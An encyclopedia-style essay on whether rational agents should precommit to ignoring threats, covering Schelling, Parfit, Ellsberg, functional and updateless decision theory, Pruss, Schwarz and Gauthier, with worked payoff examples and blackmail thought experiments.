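# Should rational agents commit in advance to ignore threats, and can they coherently withdraw a commitment that proves harmful?

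## Threats, commitments and how decision theories judge them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Threats fall under both. An agent that gives in to threats gives others a reason to make them. Committing in advance to ignore every threat can therefore look rational, since visibly ignoring threats removes that reason. But if a threat arrives anyway, keeping the commitment may bring on a disaster that a small concession would have averted, while an agent that drops its commitments as soon as they hurt may attract threats for that reason. Economists worked on the problem from the 1950s, mostly with wage bargaining and nuclear weapons in mind, and philosophers later took it up as a question about what rationality is.

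### Threats and warnings

Parfit (1984) distinguished threats from warnings in *Reasons and Persons*. Someone who says "I shall do X unless you do Y" gives a warning if doing X would be worse for the hearer but not for the speaker, and makes a threat if it would be worse for both. A landlord gives a warning if he says he will let the flat to somebody else unless the tenant signs by Friday, and would lose nothing by doing so. A driver who says he will ram any car that does not give way makes a threat, because he would wreck his own car too.

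Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already drawn much the same line. Some announcements, such as a promise to fight if attacked, only communicate the speaker's own incentives. Others concern an act that the speaker would have no incentive to perform, either before the event or after it, and they work only through the prospect of mutual harm. It is these that raise the puzzle. A person who hears a warning learns what the speaker will do in his own interest. A person who hears a threat has to guess whether the speaker will hurt himself in order to make good on his word. (Which side of the line many real demands fall on is a matter of dispute.)

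The threatener is the agent who makes a threat, and the target is the agent being threatened. A threat is credible to the extent that the target believes the threatener would carry it out if the target refused.

### A numerical example

Suppose a threatener can demand a payment from a target and can back the demand with some harm that would also cost the threatener a little. The payoffs, in any unit of value, are these:

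| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; target pays | −10 | +20 |
| Threat; target refuses; threatener carries it out | −100 | −1 |
| Threat; target refuses; threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

The last row rests on the assumption that the threatener loses nothing by backing down. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, has the same order of moves and adds conditions for calling the result extortion. The threatener must do best if the target surrenders and worst if it carries out the threat. Surrender must also leave the target worse off than if no threat had been made. The payoffs in the table meet all these conditions. If the −1 were a +1, the table would describe a warning instead, because the threatener would then do the harm for its own sake.

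Game theorists solve a sequence like this backwards, from the last decision to the first. The threatener decides last. After a refusal, it gets −1 for carrying out the threat and 0 for backing down, so it backs down if it is still free to choose. When both agents stay free at every step and know this about each other, the threat is empty. The target refuses because it can foresee that the threatener will back down, and the threatener can foresee the refusal, so it has nothing to gain by threatening.

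Suppose the threatener can bind itself to carry out its threat. Parfit calls such a person a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even when he knows that doing so will be worse for him. The threatener then no longer has a final decision about whether to carry out the threat. A target that decides only after being threatened compares −10 with −100 and pays. Anticipating this, the threatener compares +20 with 0 and makes the threat. The target ends up with −10 because it would pay if threatened.

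Suppose finally that the target has committed in advance to refusing, and that the threatener can see this. The threatener would now get −1 by threatening and 0 by leaving the target alone, so it leaves the target alone, and the target gets 0 instead of −10. The target is protected by its willingness to bear a loss of 100, which it never has to bear. Parfit calls such an agent a threat-ignorer. A standing commitment never to comply with threats can be called a refusal policy.

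This result holds only if the threatener knows about the policy and cares about its own loss of 1 when deciding whether to threaten. To meet the first condition, Parfit supposes that everyone is transparent, meaning unable to deceive anyone else. His threat-fulfiller meets the second, since he carries out the threats he has made but does not make threats that he expects to leave him worse off. A conditional threatener threatens only if it expects the target to comply. An unconditional threatener makes the threat, and carries it out, whatever the target's policy is. Against an unconditional threatener, a refusal policy yields −100 and paying yields −10, even if everyone is transparent.

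Even a conditional threatener may threaten a target that it expects to refuse. If it has bound itself to carry out its threats and thinks the target will refuse with probability q, its expected payoff from a threat is 20(1 − q) − q. This is positive until q reaches 20/21, or about 95 percent, so on these payoffs a target that refused nine times in ten would still be worth threatening.

### How giving up options can help

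A precommitment is a step an agent takes now that fixes, or makes predictable, what it will do later. In a choice that involves nobody else, an extra option cannot hurt a careful chooser, who can ignore it, so giving up options should not help. Schelling's essay is the classic statement of why bargaining differs. In bargaining, he wrote, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory.

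His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "$16,000 and no more" achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Above that price, the forfeit would exceed his gain from buying the house, which is less than $4,000, so he would now rather lose the house than pay more. If the seller can see the bet, he must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Otherwise, the buyer has given up his flexibility and gained nothing.

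The same device works for a target, which can deposit a sum that it will lose if it ever pays a threatener. With a deposit of 95, paying would cost the target 105 (10 plus 95), more than the 100 it loses by refusing. A target that considers only its own losses, and only after the threat has arrived, will therefore refuse. Any deposit above 90 is enough, and the target keeps the whole deposit if the commitment deters threats.

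Schelling noticed that the seller can undo such an arrangement by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and warning that otherwise he will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. A contract gives someone else the power to release the buyer, so the commitment is only as firm as that person is hard to reach or persuade. More generally, Schelling observed that having an "out" weakens a bargainer's commitment, to his disadvantage.

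Most of the essay concerns people who bind themselves to make demands, but Schelling also listed defences for their targets. The target's best defence is to do the disputed act before the threat comes, which leaves nothing to deter. Failing that, it can commit itself to the act, share the risk with others, as someone with full insurance does, or make itself unavailable for messages. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock system. Time locks on bank vaults serve the same purpose, since the person a robber can frighten is unable to comply. Schelling thought that real ignorance or plain obstinacy might be the best protection, because it is more convincing than a pretence. But the target has to show its obstinacy before the threatener commits itself. If the threatener has already bound itself, or does so in the mistaken belief that the target will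 give way, both sides lose.

### The threatener's problem of credibility

The threatener also has a commitment problem, since it would rather back down if the victim refuses. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture given in March 1959, centres on this problem. It uses "blackmail" for any attempt to influence another's choice by threats, including deterrence between states. In its model, the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the victim's choice or punish. Threats are inherently implausible because punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, but the threatener must still make the threat plausible enough.

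Ellsberg named four main techniques. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it will lose if it backs down, make the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear to be irrational or really be so. Ellsberg's example of the last was Hitler. Slantchev (2014) gives a similar division for threats and promises in general in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. One can reduce one's freedom of action, alter one's future payoffs, or manipulate the risk that things get out of hand.

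In the example, the threatener can commit itself with a much smaller forfeit than the target needs, which gives it an advantage in any contest of commitment between them. Carrying out the threat lowers the threatener's payoff by only 1, so any stake above 1 makes it prefer punishing to backing down. The target has to put more than 90 at risk to make its refusal equally firm.

A threat can also work when the target doubts it will be carried out. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a paper on nuclear deterrence, Ellsberg (1960) used "critical risk" for the probability of an American attack at which Soviet planners would be indifferent between striking and waiting. Similarly, if the target thinks the threatener will carry out the threat with probability p, the target loses 100p on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so its critical risk is 10 percent. Above that, a target that thinks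 only about the present threat pays, even if it believes the threatener is most likely bluffing.

A weak threat can succeed when the victim loses little by complying. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a reprint of a column by the economist Tim Harford, describes a bank robbery in December 1958. An elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter with a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it. Throwing it would only have lengthened her prison sentence, so a cool-headed teller might have refused. The teller handed over a bagful of money. When the police arrested the woman at a later robbery, her glass contained tap water. The money belonged to the bank, so the teller lost almost nothing by complying, and even a very small chance that the liquid was acid was reason enough to do so.

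The threshold also rises with the demand. Carter (2011), in *The GOP*, retells a case of Ellsberg's in which a robber with a grenade asks a teller for $5,000, gets it, and then asks for the rest after seeing there is more. The teller believes in the grenade as much as before, but he refuses because complying would now cost more. In the numerical example, raising the demand from 10 to 50 would raise the critical risk from 10 percent to 50.

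Ellsberg did not think calculation could settle such cases, because the payoffs and risks are the two parties' subjective estimates. He concluded that successful blackmail is an art rather than a matter of logic.

### How decision theories choose

So far the target has either waited for the threat and paid, or decided beforehand to refuse. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent needs some device, such as a deposit, to move from the first position to the second. Stating their disagreement requires the idea of a policy, which is a full plan covering every situation the agent might face. Bastianello and Ismail (2021) note in *Conditional strategy equilibrium* that game theorists have long called this a "strategy" in games with several moves. They extend the idea to games with simultaneous moves by defining a strategy as a function from the other players' actions to one's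 own, and they trace it to Schelling's remark that a player who threatens must commit himself to a conditional choice.

In the example, the target can adopt one of two policies, paying if threatened or refusing if threatened. A threatener who can see the target's policy has four options: threaten both payers and refusers, only payers, only refusers, or neither. The conditional threatener threatens only payers, and the unconditional threatener threatens both.

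Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it would bring about. For each state of the world s that the act cannot influence, the agent multiplies the state's probability P(s) by the value u(a, s) of doing act a in that state, and it picks the act with the highest sum Σ P(s)u(a, s). Once a credible threat has arrived, nothing the target does can change that. Paying causes a loss of 10 and refusing causes a loss of 100, so the causal agent pays. The same agent will bind itself in advance if it sees the chance in time, because a visible deposit that would cause a conditional threatener to stay away is worth up to 10 to the target. But it cannot refuse a threat simply because binding itself earlier would have been good.

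Evidential decision theory instead weighs each state by P(s | a), the probability of the state given that the agent does a, whether or not the act influences the state. Suppose that a letter lies unopened on the target's desk, and that the target must tell its bank now whether to pay if the letter contains a threat. Suppose too that the threatener correctly predicted the instruction before writing. A causal agent treats the letter's contents as fixed. If the chance of a threat is t, an instruction to pay has an expected loss of 10t and an instruction to refuse has an expected loss of 100t, so the agent instructs the bank to pay. An evidential agent treats its instruction as evidence of what the letter contains. Refusing indicates that there is no threat and paying indicates that there is one, so the agent compares 0 with −10 and instructs the bank to refuse. Once the target has opened the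 letter and read a threat, the threat is certain whichever act the agent considers, so an evidential agent that can still change its instruction pays, as a causal agent does.

An updateless agent, by contrast, refuses even after receiving the threat. Under updateless decision theory, the agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything about the case, and follows that policy even after learning which situation it is in. Functional decision theory, a close relative, recommends the same choice for a different reason. The agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure, and supposes that a threatener who predicts it well is in effect computing the output of the same procedure. It then asks what would follow if that output were different in both its own decision and the threatener's prediction. If the output is "refuse", a conditional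 threatener predicts refusal and sends no threat.

Whether an updateless agent prefers to refuse threats depends on its prior. Suppose a fraction r of the threateners it might meet are unconditional, the rest are conditional, and all of them can see its policy. If its policy is to pay, everyone threatens it and it loses 10 each time. If its policy is to refuse, only the unconditional threateners threaten it, and it loses 100r on average. Refusing is therefore better as long as r is below 10 percent. If r is 2 percent, for instance, the agent loses an average of 2 by refusing, compared with 10 by paying. An agent with that prior will refuse even when it knows it is facing an unconditional threatener, because the average already includes that case.

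The causal agent and the updateless agent can agree on every number in the table and on the merits of a refusal policy before any threat is made, but they disagree about what a rational agent compares. The causal agent compares the acts still open to it at the moment of choice, given what it now knows. The updateless agent compares whole policies from a standpoint before the threat, and counts an act as rational if it belongs to the best policy. Parfit, like the causal agent, judges the act. He grants that it can be rational to make oneself a threat-ignorer, and even to make oneself believe that ignoring threats is always rational, but he denies that this makes it rational to ignore a threat when one knows the result will be disastrous.

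### Adopting, keeping and withdrawing

It helps, then, to ask separately whether an agent should adopt a refusal policy, whether it should keep to the policy when threatened, and whether it should withdraw the policy if it proves harmful.

An agent decides whether to adopt a policy of ignoring threats before any threat arrives. It compares the 0 that a successful policy secures with the 10 that a known payer loses, with some allowance for people who threaten unconditionally. Once a threat has arrived, the agent compares −10 for paying with −100 for refusing. Parfit holds that the agent should adopt the policy but not keep it, so we can't infer whether to keep the policy from whether to adopt it.

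Withdrawal means dropping the commitment itself, so an agent that pays once but still intends to refuse the next time has not withdrawn. An agent can withdraw when it faces no threat, because it has learned something. Suppose the target adopted its policy when it believed that 2 percent of threateners were unconditional, and then finds good evidence that half of them are. It now estimates that refusing costs 50 on average and paying costs 10, and no threat is distorting its judgment. A causal agent that is still free to withdraw would do so at once. But a conditional threatener that foresees this response has a reason to supply such evidence.

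## The case for always refusing threats

The case for always refusing threats rests on deterrence. An agent that makes threats only when it expects them to work won't threaten a target it knows will refuse. On this view, a target that gives in receives most of its threats because it gives in, and it can prevent them by visibly becoming an agent that never does.

The benefit of always refusing is easy to overlook because it consists of threats that nobody makes. Suppose a hundred threateners a year would threaten a target known to pay, and two of them are unconditional. In the numerical example, a target that pays loses 10 each time, or 1,000 a year. A target that refuses is threatened only by the two unconditional threateners and loses 100 each time, or 200 a year. But each of those two would have settled for 10, so someone who looked only at the threats the refuser received, and not at the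 ninety-eight it avoided, would conclude that it chose wrongly both times.

### How many unconditional threateners a refuser can afford

Let p be the share of unconditional threateners among everyone who would threaten a payer. For each such threatener, a target loses 100p on average if it refuses and 10 if it pays, so refusing is the better policy when p is below one tenth, the same threshold as for the updateless agent's prior. The number of threateners doesn't matter because it multiplies both losses equally. This comparison leaves out the option of yielding with some probability.

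More generally, if meeting the demand means a loss of d and the threatened harm means a loss of h, refusing is better when p is below d/h. The case for refusing therefore weakens as the demand gets smaller relative to the harm. If the demand in the example fell from 10 to 1, refusing would be better only if fewer than one threatener in a hundred were unconditional.

This assumes that threateners know the target's policy or can predict it. A conditional threatener that wrongly expects payment, and has bound itself to carry out its threat, does as much damage as an unconditional one. If 2 percent of threateners are unconditional and the others misjudge a refuser with probability e, the refuser suffers the harm with probability 0.02 + 0.98e. When e is above about 8 percent, this probability exceeds one tenth and the target would do better to pay, even though 98 percent of threateners would leave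 it alone if they knew its policy. On these payoffs, a threatener gains by threatening unless it is more than about 95 percent sure that the target will refuse, so a little doubt is enough to cause such a mistake.

The case for always refusing also depends on most threateners responding to the policy once they know it. A threatener that ignores the policy, whether from malice or because it committed to its threat before checking what the policy was, counts towards p. If threateners can gain by committing first, targets also have a reason to commit early, and the two sides are in a commitment race.

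Finally, the target has to recognise threats. If it mistakes a warning for a threat and refuses, the speaker will do what he said, because he wanted to do it anyway, and a reputation for refusing could not have stopped him. In the calculation, he counts as one more unconditional threatener. The opposite mistake also harms the target, since a threatener who passes off a threat as a warning will get what he demands from a target that believes it never gives in to threats.

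### Refusing without a device

This protection works only if threateners expect the target to refuse when the threat comes, but an agent that follows causal decision theory will give in if it is still free to choose then. Schelling proposed an outside device, such as a deposit that the target loses if it gives in. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make the stronger claim that a rational agent needs no device, because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

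Their main example is Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program starts, she cannot stop it herself. She predicts the victim perfectly, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then receives a letter announcing that the program is running.

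Causal and evidential agents both pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer runs the program because she foresees this. Either agent would have paid beforehand for a way to bind itself to refuse.

A functional agent compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, its decision procedure responds to the letter with "pay". The blackmailer has predicted this and started the program, so the agent loses $1,000. In the other, the procedure responds with "refuse". The blackmailer has predicted this and left the program alone, so the agent loses nothing. The agent prefers the second world and therefore refuses, and a blackmailer who can predict this has no reason to start the program.

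Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is odd for an agent with a letter in its hand to choose by imagining a world without the letter, but they point out that the causal agent also imagines something impossible. When it considers refusing, it holds the blackmailer's prediction fixed at "pay", and so imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake. They also admit a gap in their own theory. A functional agent has to suppose that a procedure gives a different output than it actually does, which is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition.

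A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends a refuser the letter, so Yudkowsky and Soares also consider one who sometimes wrongly expects payment. If she makes this mistake 0.09 percent of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000. The functional agent therefore refuses, even when holding a letter it knows she sent by mistake. If she makes the mistake 0.11 percent of the time, refusing costs $1,100 on average and the agent pays. (The paper prints 0.011 percent here, evidently a slip.) The break-even point is d/h, which is 0.1 percent for a demand of $1,000 and a harm of $1,000,000. So even functional decision theory supports refusal only while threats against refusers are rare enough that refusing does best on average.

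Mechanical Blackmail is a later form of Counterfactual Blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). In the earlier case, an artificial agent trades on the stock market, and a researcher has its source code. The researcher can release a virus that will crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. If the harm is $150 million, d/h is two thirds, so refusal would be the better policy even if six in ten such researchers were unconditional.

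Soares and Fallenstein write that a person might say the agent should not pay even once the virus is out, because whether the agent would pay determines whether the researcher releases the virus at all. A causal agent takes the release as given, regrets it, and pays. Yet if the same causal agent were designing an agent that might face the researcher, it would build one that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein propose that an agent should first choose the best policy and then follow it in whatever situation it faces. They argue that the agent loses nothing by doing this, because it can still choose the policy of responding to each situation as it comes, if that is best.

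Despite its name, the XOR Blackmail case involves no threat, so it has nothing to do with deterrence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses it against evidential decision theory. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if either the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on getting the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. An evidential agent pays, because paying indicates that the house is sound. But paying does nothing about termites, and someone who would pay receives the letter only when there are none. Causal and functional agents both refuse, so the case does not help decide between them.

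### Why act as if one had committed?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had. A blackmailer is deterred because she expects the target to refuse, and a deposit helps only by making her expect this. Deposits and contracts also cost money, and one must foresee the threat in time to arrange them. An agent that reliably makes the right choice is protected even against threats it did not foresee.

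They also argue that a rational agent should not expect to be worse off for learning something, since it can always disregard what it has learned. But suppose a target would refuse to pay before reading a threatener's letter and would pay after reading it. If threateners can predict this, the target would do better to leave its letters unopened. Schelling's bank vaults and truck signs similarly protect people by making them unable to respond to a threat. A functional agent makes the same choice before and after reading the letter, so it has no reason to avoid reading it.

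Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on results. Agents that predictably refuse lose less to blackmailers, and anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter was such an agent. They say it would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. A causal theorist can answer that the blackmailer is punishing rational people, and that for any theory, one can invent a situation that punishes it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this blackmailer cares only whether her victims will pay, not how they reason, so anyone can escape her by predictably refusing. They call a problem "fair" if its outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, and they know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival. But they have no formal definition of fairness, so their claim rests on the cases they have tried and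 is not a proof.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz sharply criticises the theory but accepts part of this case. He grants that agents known to follow the theory are less likely to face blackmail, and that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it does best over its lifetime. He denies that the answer settles what the agent should do once someone is blackmailing it.

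### When binding oneself comes too late

Soares and Fallenstein devised Retro Blackmail to show that a causal agent can fail to protect itself even if it binds itself, or changes its own character, as soon as it sees that threats are likely. A causal theorist who accepts the argument so far might propose either remedy.

The researcher now has a copy of the trading agent's original code. After he obtains it, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. He works out from the original code what the agent will do, including whether it will rewrite itself.

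A causal agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the researcher concludes from its old code. If he concludes that it will refuse, it is safe whether or not it rewrites itself. If he concludes that it will pay, he will release the virus, and the agent will then be better off paying $100 million than refusing and losing $150 million. Rewriting itself to refuse could therefore only leave it worse off, so it doesn't. The researcher can follow this reasoning, so he releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein add that a causal agent sure of this outcome would pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

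A functional agent reasons that it and the researcher's copy run the same procedure and will reach the same conclusion. If it rewrites itself, the copy will have done so too, and the researcher will have seen that there is no money to gain. The agent therefore rewrites itself.

People do not face Retro Blackmail in this pure form because nobody has a copy of a human mind, though Yudkowsky and Soares point out that computer programs are easier to copy and often easier to predict. A threatener may still judge a person by his past conduct and decide to threaten him before that person thinks of binding himself. If the person then makes a deposit that the threatener never sees, it deters nobody and only makes paying more expensive. An outside device works only if it is in place and visible before the threatener decides. An agent that was always going to refuse has no such deadline, although it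 still depends on the threatener to predict it correctly.

### Refusal as keeping faith with one's past self

Many people cannot accept that it is rational to let oneself be ruined when a small payment would prevent it. A recent proposal keeps the policy of refusing threats but drops the claim that refusing is rational. It treats functional and updateless theories as accounts of commitment, or how an agent should bind its future self, and uses ordinary decision theory to determine which act is rational.

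Causal theorists accept that anyone who can bind himself to refuse blackmail before it arrives should do so. Since nobody can foresee every such situation, the proposal is that it would be better to make one general commitment now, to do in any situation whatever it would have been best to have committed oneself to do. An agent that makes this commitment and can keep it will behave as a functional or updateless agent does. When a threat comes, it may well think that paying is the best act available, but it refuses out of loyalty to its earlier self. People do something similar on a small scale when they get up early because they resolved to the night before. Schwarz likewise describes a family of decision theories, including functional decision theory, that generalise the suggestion that we should all bind ourselves in advance, extending it to cover even problems we do not expect to face.

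The new reading leaves the agent's behaviour almost unchanged, but defenders of refusal no longer have to claim that a choice made today can in some sense settle what a blackmailer predicted yesterday. They can even agree with Parfit that it is rational to become someone who ignores threats and irrational to ignore the threat. Much of the dispute over which act is rational then seems to be about how to use the word "rational".

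He has to show that agents can make and keep such a commitment. For humans, that is a question of psychology, and the answer may be different when lives are at stake. He also has to say what the commitment covers. An agent that asks what it would have been best to commit to must answer from some earlier set of beliefs, and the answer can depend on which set it uses. A commitment made today also cannot change a prediction the threatener has already made, as in Retro Blackmail. Supporters reply that hardly anyone has ever modelled a human closely enough for this to matter, which seems right for people but less obviously right for programs.

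The readings also differ on withdrawal. If refusing is the rational act, an agent that gives in has chosen badly. But if the reason to refuse is to keep a commitment, the agent may have chosen well by ordinary standards and gone wrong only in breaking that commitment. One can then ask whether its earlier self would have wanted the commitment to apply in these circumstances.

### Making it painful to give in

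In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment* (2015), the philosopher Alexander Pruss examines these blackmail cases using causal decision theory. He points out that an agent able to adopt a policy of refusal can also drop it. Once the threat has arrived, the agent does better by dropping the policy, so a good predictor will go ahead with the threat. His solution is to imagine an agent that can lower the value it places on any outcome as far as it likes, but can never raise a value again.

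In the numerical example, such an agent could lower the value it places on paying from −10 to −110. If a threat comes, refusing gives it −100 and paying gives it −110, so even a causal agent refuses, and a conditional threatener that sees this makes no threat. The agent cannot undo the change, because that would mean raising a value. It could make itself pay by also lowering the value of refusing below −110, but it would end up with −110 instead of −100, so it has no reason to do so. Any penalty above 90 is enough, as with Schelling's deposit, but the deposit depends on a third party who might release the target, and this method does not.

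Pruss models commitments in general as lowering the value of the outcomes in which one fails to keep them. He argues that a bonus for success would not work, because people would then have reason to promise things they were going to do anyway, such as eating breakfast. The penalty could be mechanical, such as a robot that gives the agent a painful shock if the agent gives in to a threat. In a comment below the post, Pruss suggests that failing to keep a commitment may itself make a person's life go worse, whether or not the person feels guilty.

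Schwarz similarly argues that a man with a strong sense of pride might rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit. Refusing is then better by his own values, and a blackmailer who knows him will look for someone else. Schwarz concludes that designers can make agents resist blackmail by changing what the agents care about, without changing how they choose.

Pride and self-punishment thus give a causal agent the protection that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for their agent, provided that the threatener knows about them before it decides. They do not help with Retro Blackmail, because a causal agent has no reason to penalise itself once it thinks it cannot influence the threatener's prediction. Pruss's agent is safe from the temptation to give in only because it cannot remove the penalty it has set for itself. If it later finds that half of the threateners it might meet are unconditional,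 it will lose 50 on average, where an ordinary payer would lose 10.

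## The case that refusing is irrational once a threat has been made

An agent may have excellent reasons to become known for refusing to give in to threats, because most threateners will then leave it alone. Whether it should refuse when someone threatens it anyway is a separate question, and Parfit wrote two short stories to show how much the two answers can differ.

### The bomb and the coconut

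Parfit starts from the self-interest theory, under which an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be the best available act for himself. He imagines transparent people who never do what they believe will be worse for them. Any one of them would gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller. He could refuse to join in work unless he got the largest share, and the others would give it to him because they would lose more by holding out. He could even make them his slaves by threatening to destroy everyone.

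People can protect themselves from a threat-fulfiller by becoming threat-ignorers, whom he has no reason to threaten. Parfit supposes that to become a threat-ignorer, or to convince others that he is one, a person must believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. On the self-interest theory, it is then rational to make oneself believe this. Parfit asks whether that shows the belief to be true.

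In his story My Slavery, two people share a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller who makes the other work for him by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. Killing him would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. He has to leave his slave a life worth living, since otherwise the slave would lose nothing by refusing. The slave can free himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. The bomber might still threaten him, but the risk is small and the gain is very large, so it is rational for the slave to change himself, including his beliefs.

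How I End My Slavery continues the story. The former slave has picked a coconut. For a moment the bomber forgets the other man has changed, and he repeats his usual threat to blow them both up unless he gets what he wants. The former slave knows the bomber will carry out the threat. He refuses because he now believes that refusing is rational, and they both die.

Parfit thinks this refusal is plainly irrational, because it is disastrous for the man who refuses and better for nobody. He judges the man less harshly, since the man acts on a belief that it was rational for him to acquire, and calls him "rationally irrational". Parfit rejects the principle that if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational.

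A reader who thinks the man was right to refuse will not give up the principle because of the coconut story. But Parfit has another argument that does not depend on anyone's reaction to the story. The belief that it is rational to ignore threats at a loss to oneself contradicts the self-interest theory. If the belief is true, the theory is false, and a false theory's implication that we should hold a belief does not support that belief. A false theory might also imply that we should believe the Earth is flat. So showing that it is in our interest to believe refusal is rational does not show that refusal is rational.

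Parfit sees nothing wrong with a theory of rationality on which it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and he describes a parallel in ethics. Clare believes that she ought always to do what makes the outcome best. She can give her child some benefit or give a stranger much greater ones, and she chooses her child out of love. By her own standard, she acts wrongly. But it would also be wrong for her to stop loving her child, since a world in which parents love their children goes better on the whole. Parfit calls her act blameless wrongdoing. The man with the coconut likewise had good reason to acquire a disposition that then led him to a bad act.

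### Reasons for a whole course of action

The philosopher David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that this split between disposition and act comes from a mistake about reasons. He accepts that a person's aim is for his life to go as well as possible, but denies that the person should therefore judge each act only by its consequences.

His main example, adapted from Hume, involves two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's in two weeks, and each would do better if they harvested together than alone. Once the first farmer has had his neighbour's help, returning it would be work with no benefit to him. He is selling his farm and retiring to Florida, so his reputation does not matter, and he is indifferent to his neighbour. If he judges acts only by their later effects, he will not help. The neighbour foresees this and will not help him, so both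 harvest alone.

The first farmer would like to give a sincere assurance that he will return the help, and his neighbour is good at spotting an insincere one. But he cannot sincerely assure anyone that he will do something he expects to have sufficient reason not to do. Even if the reason to help is stronger today than it will be in a fortnight, he can foresee the change, so he cannot be sincere now.

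Gauthier then considers an objector, who he says might be Parfit. The objector tells the farmer to talk himself into the false belief that returning help is rational. Gauthier finds no contradiction in this advice, but he thinks it a mistake to accept an account on which good reasoning defeats its own purpose when another account avoids this. On his own account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if such deliberation supports it. Giving the assurance and then helping is the best course the farmer can choose as a whole, so helping is rational when the time comes. He would gain more by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but he cannot choose that combination, because choosing it would make the assurance insincere.

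Parfit and Gauthier disagree about whether an act can be rational or irrational independently of the reasoning behind it. Parfit thinks an irrational act can be part of a disposition that benefits the agent, just as a false belief can be useful to hold and still be false. Gauthier replies that the standard for beliefs is truth, whereas the only standard for practical reasoning is how well it serves the agent's aim.

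Gauthier applies this to the toxin puzzle, devised by Gregory Kavka. At midnight, a rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The scholar is very good at judging intentions, and he pays whether or not you go on to drink. In the morning you have nothing to gain by drinking, so Kavka thinks drinking can't be rational. Gauthier points out that people would pay to be strapped to a couch overnight with the toxin on a timer, if the scholar accepted this as proof of their intention, and that simply making up one's mind is cheaper. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

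### When to keep a commitment

Gauthier thinks that people should break some commitments. If someone sincerely promises to meet a friend tomorrow come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, he should break the promise. But it would be too lax to release people from every commitment that was irrational to make, a rule Gauthier considers. A buyer who offers $100 for something he should have known he could get for $50 has made a poor offer, but if he felt free to back out of any offer he came to think excessive, nobody would sell to him.

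So Gauthier proposes that an agent should keep a commitment if he expects his life to go at least as well, when he keeps it in the best way he now can, as it would have gone if he had never made a commitment of this kind. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and he should do whatever is now best for him. By this test the buyer should pay, because he is still better off than if he had made no offer, but the promise to meet the friend fails.

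Threats do badly by this standard. In another farming story, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop contributing, since the other needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. The second neighbour threatens to let it go to ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no lane. If he had never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to losing it. Carrying out the threat is therefore irrational, and because he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make it. Threats differ from the assurance in the harvest story because a person has to carry out a threat only after it has failed, but has to honour an assurance after it has worked.

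Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence in earlier papers, and he admits that this result embarrasses him. His earlier view was that an agent who rightly judged a commitment worth making should keep it however things turned out. He now objects that carrying out a failed threat ignores what the agent has learned from its failure. The agent made the threat because he thought it was his best option, and he now knows that it was not.

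The stricter test also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose a farmer values harvesting alone at 5, and exchanging help will be worth 8 to him with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. He can expect 6.4 from the exchange, so he would like to promise his help. But if his luck is bad, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so under the test he should break it. The most he can sincerely promise is to help if his luck is good. In Gauthier's example that is not enough for the neighbour, who expects 8 from such a promise and gets 9 by working alone.

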